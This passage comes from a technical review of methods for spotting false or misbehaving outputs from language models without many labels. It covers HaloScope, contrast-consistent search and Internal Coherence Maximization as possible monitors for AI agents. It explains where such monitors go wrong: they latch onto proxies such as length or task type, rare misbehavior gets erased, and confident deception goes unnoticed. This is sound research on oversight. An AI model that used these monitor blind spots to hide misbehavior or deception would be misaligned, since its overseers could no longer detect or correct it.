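The most successful follow-up, *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025), came largely from the same laboratory and added a few gold labels. Park, Du and colleagues argue that a model's activations often don't separate true from false answers clearly, because training rewards the model for predicting text. Their method learns a single vector and adds it to the activations at an early or middle layer, so that true and false answers form two tighter clusters at the final layer. The vector is used only for detection, and the model generates its answers without it.

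The method first learns the vector from 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for the other datasets. It then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabeled answers, requiring the overall proportion of false answers to match that of the labeled set. It adds the 128 most confident pseudo-labels to the labeled set and trains again. About 95% of these pseudo-labels were correct on TruthfulQA and 89% on TriviaQA.

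With LLaMA-3.1 8B, the new method reached an AUROC of 84.2 on TruthfulQA, close to the 85.5 it achieved when every answer had a gold label. HaloScope got 70.6 in the same test, slightly below plain perplexity at 71.4. HaloScope did much better with Qwen-2.5 7B, scoring 81.3 against the new method's 87.3, so its success depends heavily on which model produced the activations.

The unlabeled answers contributed a fairly small part of the new result. The first stage alone, with 32 labels, reached 80.9 on TruthfulQA. Adding the unlabeled answers raised that by 3.3 points, and raised scores on the other three datasets by 3.2 to 4.9 points. Park and colleagues also ran a better transfer test, applying a detector trained on TruthfulQA directly to TriviaQA. It scored 79.8, compared with 84.0 for one trained on TriviaQA.

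This method would fail at the first step if misbehavior were rare. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample of 32 outputs would usually contain no bad examples. A developer could find some by searching for them, but then the proportion of bad examples in the labeled set would not reflect the proportion in traffic, and the second stage relies on the two being equal.

Other work uses no gold labels. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) presents IRIS, a detector that uses a model's internal states while the model checks whether a statement is true. On three datasets, IRIS was 3.2%, 7.0% and 10.2% more accurate than the best earlier label-free method. In the same experiments, two earlier label-free methods mostly did worse than asking the model whether the statement was true.

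The broadest comparison so far is much less favorable to HaloScope. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and scoring for every detector. Two of the *OpenHalDet* researchers also co-wrote the HaloScope paper. These are the results for two Qwen3 models.

| Detector | Question answering, 8B | Question answering, 14B | Tool calls, 8B | Tool calls, 14B |
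|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 59.2 | 56.6 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| Perplexity | 66.6 | 67.2 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on gold labels | 80.9 | 74.0 | 89.8 | 88.0 |

The last two columns measure whether a model called the right software tool in the right way. They are the closest to the work of an AI agent, though they still measure mistakes rather than misbehavior. The supervised classifier did very well on them and HaloScope did little better than guessing, so the activations contained the information but HaloScope picked up something else.

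This version of HaloScope differed from the original in ways that may have hurt it. It used a simpler classifier, and by default it read the final layer, although the original paper found that middle layers work best. SAPLMA also read the final layer by default. But Li and colleagues used the gold labels of the whole training set to choose HaloScope's number of directions, its threshold, and which end of the score counted as false, which is more help from labels than the original method had. A carefully tuned HaloScope would probably have scored higher than 57 to 59, but a developer without many labels can't tune it carefully.

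### Did the detectors learn about truth?

A high AUROC on these benchmarks may overstate what a detector has learned, partly because many papers have scored answers automatically with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A correct answer in a long sentence shares only a small part of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE tends to mark it wrong.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how such scoring errors affect the AUROC. Random errors pull every detector's result towards 50 without favoring any of them, but errors that depend on something that also affects the detector bias the result. For example, if the scoring marks long correct answers as false and a detector gives high scores to long answers, each of these errors counts as a success for the detector.

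This bias is large. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-scored several detectors using a language model to judge correctness, after checking on 200 answers that this judge agreed with human annotators far better than ROUGE did. On one dataset, perplexity's AUROC fell from 85.2 to 58.4. The AUROC of EigenScore, which measures how much a model's activations vary across repeated answers, fell from 87.3 to 66.9. EigenScore's output also correlated above 0.8 with answer length. Just repeating the sentences in an answer raised a ROUGE-based AUROC from 85.2 to 96.4.

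HaloScope was not among the detectors in either re-evaluation, but its original paper contains a relevant check. When Du and colleagues replaced BLEURT with ROUGE on TruthfulQA, EigenScore jumped from 51.9 to 67.3 and semantic entropy fell from 62.2 to 47.0. HaloScope stayed in first place at 74.2, though its lead shrank from 10.7 points to 6.4. This is somewhat reassuring. However, both measures compare an answer with a reference text, so they may share a bias, and agreement between them can't rule that out. (In the follow-up, Park and colleagues report that their own method's results hold up when GPT-4o judges the answers.)

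The evidence is mixed on whether length predicts falsehood even when the scoring is good. *The Illusion of Progress* used a language model as the judge and found that the average length of several answers to a question reached an AUROC of about 72, close to some elaborate detectors. Santilli and colleagues found that length did well under word-overlap scoring but came last when language models judged correctness. These results disagree less than they seem to, because in the first paper the length of a single Llama answer also did worse than all the established detectors. That paper counted refusals as hallucinations, which may have improved length's results if refusals were longer than ordinary short answers.

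The role of length probably depends on the task. *HalluCXR* (2026) studied models that describe chest X-rays. On the full dataset, a classifier that used only response length scored 84.3, compared with 85.8 for one with several other features. But on specific questions with short answers, length scored 44.9, slightly worse than guessing. A monitor that had learned to rely on length would therefore score well on the full dataset but be useless on those questions.

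Two papers come closest to answering this objection, having found that length had little effect on detectors' scores. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the hallucination rate rose from 27% for the shortest fifth of responses to 85% for the longest, yet the detectors' scores showed no consistent dependence on length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured the correlation between a model's confidence and the length of its answer, then removed the part due to wrong answers being both longer and less confident. Almost no correlation remained on one dataset, and about −0.18 remained on TriviaQA. Neither paper settles the question for HaloScope, whose dependence on length remains unknown.

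Properties other than length can also serve as proxies for truth. Dubanowska and colleagues examined RAGTruth, a dataset with three tasks, one of which produced far more hallucinations than the others. They built a detector that ignored the answer and flagged everything from that task. It reached an AUROC of 71.2, while a leading method based on the model's internals reached 73.3. Within that task, the leading method scored 39.5. The task's prompts contained data in a distinctive format, which a simple probe could recognize perfectly from the activations.

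This is an example in real data of the topic problem from the worked example. It also affected classifiers trained on gold labels. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained such classifiers on RAGTruth and tested them on another dataset, they did little better than guessing. Even with gold labels, a classifier can learn the wrong property if it is easier to learn and predicts the labels almost as well as the right one. In deployment traffic, where misbehavior may be concentrated in a few kinds of task, a monitor could get a high AUROC just by recognizing those tasks.

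Detectors also do worse on some false answers than their average performance indicates. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped questions by how often the people or things in the question and answer appear together in text. When they appeared together often, models were more confident and consistent even in their wrong answers, and most detectors did barely better than guessing. A model that deliberately misleads a user may also be confident, so detectors that rely on uncertainty may miss the deception too.

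## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth through negation

HaloScope works only if truth is already among the largest differences in a model's activations. Two years earlier, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had tried to create that difference on purpose. It gave a model pairs of texts that were identical except that one ended with a true answer and the other with a false one. Because both texts have the same topic, length and language, the remaining difference between them should have something to do with truth. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations along which the two texts get opposite values.

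Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. A model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one that learns to please raters may make errors that the raters can't detect. A developer could turn the method into a monitor for misbehavior by adding a question to each transcript, such as "Did the agent do anything the user had not authorized?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Burns and colleagues did not try this. They tested the method on the sentiment of reviews, the topics of texts, reading comprehension and common sense, so their results are only indirect evidence about detecting misbehavior.

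### How the method works

The method starts with a yes-or-no question $q_i$, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes a contrast pair by appending "Yes" to one copy, written $x_i^+$, and "No" to another, written $x_i^-$. Nobody has to know which answer is right. The model processes both texts, and the method records the activations at the last token of each, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

Two things differ within each pair. One text is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is much easier to detect. To remove the second difference, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts:

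$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

This step, called normalization, gives the two groups the same average, so no probe can separate them just by the typical effect of the last word.

A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\theta$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

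$$L = \underbrace{\left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. It would therefore also be zero for a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Here is the loss for three pairs of outputs.

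| $p$ for "Yes" | $p$ for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first pair is good because the probe gives a high probability to cats being mammals and a correspondingly low one to the opposite. The second is bad because the probe rates both answers as likely to be true. But a probe that gives 0.1 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" also has a loss of 0.01, even though it has the two answers reversed.

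To answer a question, the method averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The method doesn't determine whether a result above 0.5 means true or false, and Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation was more accurate on the test labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If statements A and B fall on opposite sides of 0.5, exactly one of them is true, so "A and B" is false, and whichever side it falls on must be the false side. This requires the model to handle "and" correctly.

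### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, each split evenly between the two answers. The table gives percent accuracy for three of the models and the average across five. The average leaves out T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
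| Contrast-consistent search | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Main direction of the pair differences | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Probe trained on gold labels | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The method was four points more accurate on average than asking the model, even after the researchers had adjusted the model's answers so that each came up half the time. It was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. These results were surprising in 2022 because the probe was trained without labels or the model's answers. A probe trained on gold labels did 12.5 points better, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the method failed to extract.

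To test whether the probe could find knowledge that a model's output concealed, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence of concealed knowledge than it looks. Correct answers had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, and the absurd ones had little effect on most of the other models, so the unusual format may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The result also depended on where the probe read the activations. In UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the network that writes the output, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The researchers also list as a limitation that no model in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone.

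The transfer results are more impressive. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately. A probe that had learned some quirk of product reviews should not be able to answer questions about common sense. (The researchers did normalize each new dataset separately, so a probe needs a batch of examples from a new source before it can judge any of them.)

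### The argument for the method

The case for expecting the probe to find truth, rather than something else, runs roughly as follows.

1. A model's activations represent whether a statement is true, in a form that a simple probe can read.
2. Truth obeys negation, so exactly one text in each contrast pair is true.
3. Few other features of the activations obey negation.
4. Therefore, a probe whose outputs obey negation has probably found truth.

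The success of the probe with gold labels supports the first premise, at least for easy questions. Burns and colleagues note that this premise requires the model both to be able to judge a statement and to actually do so while reading it. In a mildly encouraging later result, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction become more alike as models become more capable. The second premise is safe for clear-cut questions, but "Did the agent exceed its instructions?" may not always be clear-cut.

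The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this premise is badly wrong as a claim about the loss.

### Every yes-or-no feature achieves the best possible loss

Let $h$ be any rule at all that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might assign 1 to questions in Portuguese and 0 to the rest. The first theorem concerns the probe defined by

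$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

The theorem states that this probe has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and that it classifies every question according to $h$. The proof is just substitution. The consistency term becomes

$$\left[h(q_i) - \bigl(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\bigr)\right]^2 = \left[h(q_i) - h(q_i)\right]^2 = 0.$$

Because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, one of $h(q_i)$ and $1 - h(q_i)$ must be 0, so the confidence term is

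$$\min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0.$$

Finally, the averaged prediction is $\frac{1}{2}\left[h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right] = h(q_i)$, which completes the proof.

In the Portuguese example, the probe accepts "Yes" and rejects "No" whenever the question is in Portuguese, and does the reverse for every other question. Its answers are perfectly consistent and confident, but unrelated to the truth. This is possible because negation relates only the two answers to the same question, and doesn't constrain how answers to different questions relate. With 1,000 questions, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to choose an answer to each, and all of them achieve the best possible loss.

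The outputs of a real probe never quite reach 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for imperfect probes. Take any probe and any classification you like. There is another probe that produces that classification and has exactly the same loss as the first. To construct it, replace $p$ with $1 - p$ for both texts in every pair whose answer needs to change. If a pair had outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, it now has 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum misses 1 by the same amount. (The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, because the original slightly favors low numbers.)

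### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a probe with one weight per activation can express those functions or that training would find them. Neither language nor final word alone gives the right outputs, so to sort questions by language, the probe would need a direction that encodes the combination of the two, which a model might not have.

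The outcome therefore depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a training procedure reach one solution when many fit equally well. This bias can come from the model, the prompt or the optimization algorithm, and it could happen to favor truth. The original results suggest that it often does on simple, balanced datasets. But then we would trust the probe mainly because it has worked before on similar data, and the logic of negation would add very little support. That is a much weaker basis for trusting a monitor, because the developer wants to use it where nobody can check the answers.

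### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues next looked for cases in which training actually picks the wrong feature. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and two versions of T5, one of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. All three models are very old by now. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They also compared contrast-consistent search with two standard methods applied to the differences within pairs, principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which divides the examples into clusters.

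The first experiment used film reviews, with contrast pairs that called each review positive or negative. The researchers ended a random half of the prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", using the same word for both texts in a pair. All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on Chinchilla to about 50%, or chance. Principal component analysis and k-means mostly separated Banana from Shed instead, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some with 100% accuracy. But the two standard methods still did well on a dataset about the topics of texts, and the instruction-tuned T5 was more resistant.

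*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for how a word shared by both texts in a pair can still matter, even though pairing was meant to cancel such features out. Suppose the model has a direction for the combination of the answer and the extra word. Texts ending in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed" lie at +1 along it, and the other two combinations lie at −1. The "positive" texts then average zero, as do the "negative" ones, so normalization changes nothing. But the difference within a pair is +2 for every Banana pair and −2 for every Shed pair, which separates the two groups perfectly. A linear probe needs this kind of combined direction to realize the first theorem.

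Deployment traffic is unlikely to end in "Banana", so the next experiment used a more natural prompt. Before the final answer, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion, mostly regardless of the review. This took only one statement of the opinion with Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but several repetitions with the instruction-tuned T5.

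The probe may have found Alice's beliefs inside the model, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a more mundane explanation fits their results equally well. The word "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and once at the end of the prompt, and the probe may just have detected whether the two words match. That feature is also consistent under negation, since exactly one text in each pair repeats Alice's word. Under either explanation, the probe did not track whether the review was positive, but only the first supports the stronger worry that these methods confuse a model's knowledge with that of a character it is simulating.

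A third experiment avoided the repeated word. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, and the prompt gave examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. Almost half the runs of contrast-consistent search with Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts but did well on the rest. This looks like what a monitor's designer should fear most, a probe that is accurate except on one subject where somebody has an agenda.

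There are reasons for caution, however. The standard methods stayed accurate on company texts, as did the instruction-tuned T5, while the ordinary T5 failed in a different way. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models. Also, because the prompt ended with "Alice says" followed by a choice, a probe that predicts Alice's choice has arguably judged that sentence correctly.

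### The wording of the prompt

The label-free methods sometimes failed even without a planted distraction. Farquhar and colleagues used three prompts to ask Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA's misleading questions were true. The first was a plain question, the second began with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. The methods did worst with the plain question, though the pattern was less regular in the other models.

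In a similar experiment by Laurito and colleagues, the prompt's wording mostly changed how prominent the information about truth was. On another set of deceptive claims, the main direction of the pair differences gave an accuracy of 66% with the plain wording and 79% with either alternative. A probe trained on gold labels scored 81% with all three, so the information was there each time. This weakens the objection that an instruction to avoid myths is relevant because it might cause the model to start judging truth, which Burns and colleagues had said was necessary. A developer with no labels could not have known that the plain question was the bad choice.

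### Does the consistency loss matter?

Farquhar and colleagues also checked how often contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis gave the same answers. If two methods are each 80% accurate and err independently, they agree on 68% of questions. In every case, the methods agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. The two methods also performed similarly in the original results, with average accuracies of 71.2% and 70.1%. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the special loss contributes little.

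That seems right, but it doesn't follow that negation is useless. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After normalization both average zero, so, as Laurito and colleagues show,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

The first two terms measure confidence, since they are large when texts lie far from zero. The last term measures consistency, since it adds to the variance when the two texts in a pair lie on opposite sides of zero. Principal component analysis maximizes this variance, so it too looks for confident and consistent directions. The useful part of the method is the contrast pairs. Contrast-consistent search has much the same weakness as HaloScope, because it tends to find whatever varies most.

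### Are there few enough candidates to check?

Burns had already proposed an answer to part of this problem in 2022. A model may well have several features that behave like truth, such as one for what is true and another for what a typical person would believe. If there are only a few, researchers could find them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. A feature for human opinion, for example, should not clearly favor either answer on questions that no human can answer.

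Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few candidates. A model can predict internet text more easily if it keeps track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs could be a candidate. They expect methods that add more logical rules to have the same problem. A rule about "and" might eliminate Banana and Shed, but a coherent person's opinions would also satisfy it.

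Nobody has counted these features, so the disagreement remains open. The number may matter less than it seems, because ten gold labels could in principle pick one candidate out of 1,024 if each label eliminated half of those remaining. It is harder to get labels for questions on which the candidates disagree. To separate what a model represents as true from what people believe, we would need correct answers to questions that people get wrong.

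### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors directly with a method called cluster normalization. It first averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. Averaging cancels out the final answer, and also its truth if true and false answers shift the activations in opposite directions. It leaves whatever the two texts share, including an extra word. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages, and the method normalizes the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each group.

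In the Banana example, the "positive" texts in the Banana group all lie at +1 along the troublesome direction, and the "negative" texts all lie at −1. Subtracting the average of each set from its texts moves them all to zero along that direction, which removes the distraction. These are the average accuracies, in percent, with the open model Mistral-7B.

| Experiment | Contrast-consistent search | With clusters | Principal component analysis | With clusters | Gold labels |
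|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Deceptive claims, plain wording | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| Deceptive claims, Professor Smith | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

The repair works well against random words but doesn't reduce sensitivity to the prompt's wording, because there is no distractor to remove. The Alice result is harder to interpret. Clustering raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search by 21 points, but few of the original probes had been predicting Alice's opinion, and most were just inaccurate. Probes on other models predicted her opinion more often, though less often than Farquhar and colleagues had found. Laurito and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a simulated character.

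Another repair, proposed in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), defines consistency in relative terms, which makes the problem linear and solvable with standard algebra. This removes the need for random starting weights, so the large differences between runs should disappear. The same paper confirms an earlier finding that models encode truth together with polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. This is a problem for a method that relies on negation to isolate truth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a related problem, that the standard direction it tested encoded "answer-ness" more than correctness. No repair has yet proved dependable outside laboratory examples. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no technique that reliably handled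 their more realistic tests.

### When almost every answer is "No"

All the original experiments used balanced labels, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that unbalanced ones can stop the method from finding truth. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the right answer to "Did the agent misbehave?" is always "No". Every "Yes" text is then false and every "No" text is true, so normalization removes the information about truth along with the information about the final word.

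If a few outputs are bad, some of the signal remains, but the variance it contributes shrinks as bad outputs become rarer, as it did for HaloScope. When 0.01% of outputs are bad, that variance is about 2,500 times smaller than on a balanced dataset, so almost any other feature that remains after normalization would contribute more.

Cluster normalization could make matters worse. It clusters transcripts by the average of each pair, which removes information about which answer is right but not about what the agent did. If all the transcripts with deleted files fell into one cluster, and every deletion was unauthorized, "Yes" would be true throughout that cluster. Normalizing within it would then erase the evidence of misbehavior, just as it erased "Banana".

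## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels that predict one another

Contrast-consistent search can settle on the wrong feature because negation connects only the two answers to a single question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) added a condition that connects different questions. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which a language model can predict each one from all the others.

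Suppose someone marks 100 solutions to arithmetic problems as true or false. If the marks follow correctness, a reader who knows arithmetic can work out the rule from 99 of them and predict the last. This doesn't work if the marks are random. ICM uses a language model as the reader and searches for marks that the model can predict from one another. These marks become pseudo-labels for training a classifier.

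### The score

Each example $x_i$ is a text that ends in a claim, such as a math problem with a proposed solution, and its label $y_i$ is "True" or "False". The model is a pretrained one, meaning that it has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. To test a label, the method puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to this one. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the labeled set $D$:

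$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model's probability. The sum is never positive, and it gets closer to zero as the labels become easier to predict.

The second part of the score counts contradictions. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the labels on examples $i$ and $j$ contradict each other and 0 if they don't. Then $\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}$, and the full score is

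$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to one math problem can't both be right, and "A is better than B" can't be true together with "B is better than A".

### Four examples

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with these claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
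2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one of claims 1 and 2 should be true, and the same goes for claims 3 and 4. The table shows the scores for four ways of labeling the claims, with $\alpha = 1$. The probabilities are invented to illustrate how the parts of the score interact.

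| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 |

The first row scores highest on predictability alone, because a language model that has just read "True" three times predicts "True" again, whatever the claims are about. The penalty rules this row out because both pairs contain a contradiction (the formula counts each pair twice, once in each order). The correct labels in the second row then have the highest score.

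The third row reverses every label and also contains no contradictions. It scores lower only because the model has learned what "harmless" means. ICM therefore relies on the wording of the task to determine which way the labels go, whereas contrast-consistent search needs extra information to determine which side means "true".

The penalty is weaker in practice than in this table. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha = 50$, and at that setting the all-True row would again score highest, at −14.3 against −21.1. They found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. Without any consistency rule, the search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, one of their datasets, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

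*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) addresses the same collapse in a closely related method by adding a term that rewards using all possible answers equally often. That term would be a bad choice for training a monitor, because nearly all of a monitor's labels should be "fine".

A consistency rule doesn't solve this problem for monitors either. Suppose a developer writes two claims about each transcript, "the agent exceeded its instructions" and "the agent stayed within its instructions", and requires that exactly one be labeled true. Labeling every transcript as harmless satisfies this rule and makes the labels very predictable.

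### The search

There are far too many possible labelings for ICM to try them all. It starts by giving random labels to about eight examples and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in view of the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the two examples and keep the one with the best score.
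4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount $\Delta$, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.

Accepting some changes for the worse helps the search escape from a poor early labeling. The search accepts fewer of these changes as the "temperature" $T$ falls from its starting value of 10. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start but only about a 2% chance by step 1,000. The search can also revisit old labels, so it can correct early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues started from entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

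### Results on standard tasks

The main experiments tested Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. The models judged whether solutions to school math problems were correct (GSM8K), whether answers to misleading questions were correct (TruthfulQA), which of two responses was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows percent accuracy on new examples for each source of training labels. The last column is for a contrast-consistent probe, with its best layer and orientation chosen using the correct answers.

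| Task | ICM | Human or gold labels | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | not reported |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, the competing labels came from one annotator per example and the test used the majority opinion of four people, so ICM beat ordinary human labeling but not gold labels.

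The gender task tests whether ICM can bring out an ability that people lack. Five annotators labeled 100 of the test pairs, and Wen and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for ICM. A hundred pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. Training on these annotators' labels would have produced a worse classifier than using ICM without human labels.

To check whether this is just because the models tolerate some wrong labels, Wen and colleagues prompted them with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. The models did substantially worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same on surveys of political and social opinions, where ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones by about eight points.

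ICM's errors probably do little harm on these tasks because they are consistent with a concept close to the one being tested. If the model's concept of misbehavior were wrong, the labels would still be coherent, and a monitor might learn the wrong concept from them just as efficiently.

All four tasks differ greatly from detecting rare misbehavior. Their training sets were roughly balanced, and correctness, common misconceptions, helpfulness and gender are all familiar subjects in the text models learn from.

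### Training an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for a chat assistant. They had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. Another reward model learned from the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. They then trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with each reward model, for 250,000 episodes.

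The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they measure how highly that model rates the responses. The faster learning may not be a good sign, because it could mean the reward is easier to exploit.

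ICM did less well when the reward models were tested directly. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 examples, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. It reached 66% on two hard test sets where most reward models did little better than chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM had a slight advantage. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the project in which a Haiku-based assistant trained with ICM beat its human-supervised counterpart. Human labels therefore did better relative to ICM with the stronger model, but the researchers expect ICM to win once models are far better than people at the tasks.

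This experiment used a scalable variant of ICM because long examples don't all fit into one prompt. The variant splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. Within each group of linked claims, the most confident label then determines the others. This procedure is close to the self-training a developer would use to update a monitor on its own labels.

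### A preference the model couldn't guess

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

Nothing moves the search towards the "sun" rule, even though labels that follow it are perfectly consistent and a model could probably infer the rule from enough examples. The search starts from random labels and proposes whichever label the model gives the higher probability, and the model's judgment of whether a poem is good has nothing to do with the sun.

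A company may have rules that are just as arbitrary, such as letting agents delete files in one directory but not in another that looks the same. A developer can write such a rule into the task description, but then the information comes from the developer, not from unlabeled traffic. Wen and colleagues agree that people still have to specify the task and check how the model interprets it.

### Simpler methods and a failed rerun

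*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tests which of ICM's ingredients matter. Its main alternative to ICM is bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model first labels some examples with no others in the prompt. It then labels a new batch with eight of these guesses in the prompt as examples, and labels from that batch go into the final prompt, up to 128 at a time. The method never calculates mutual predictability, though conditioning on earlier labels probably increases it.

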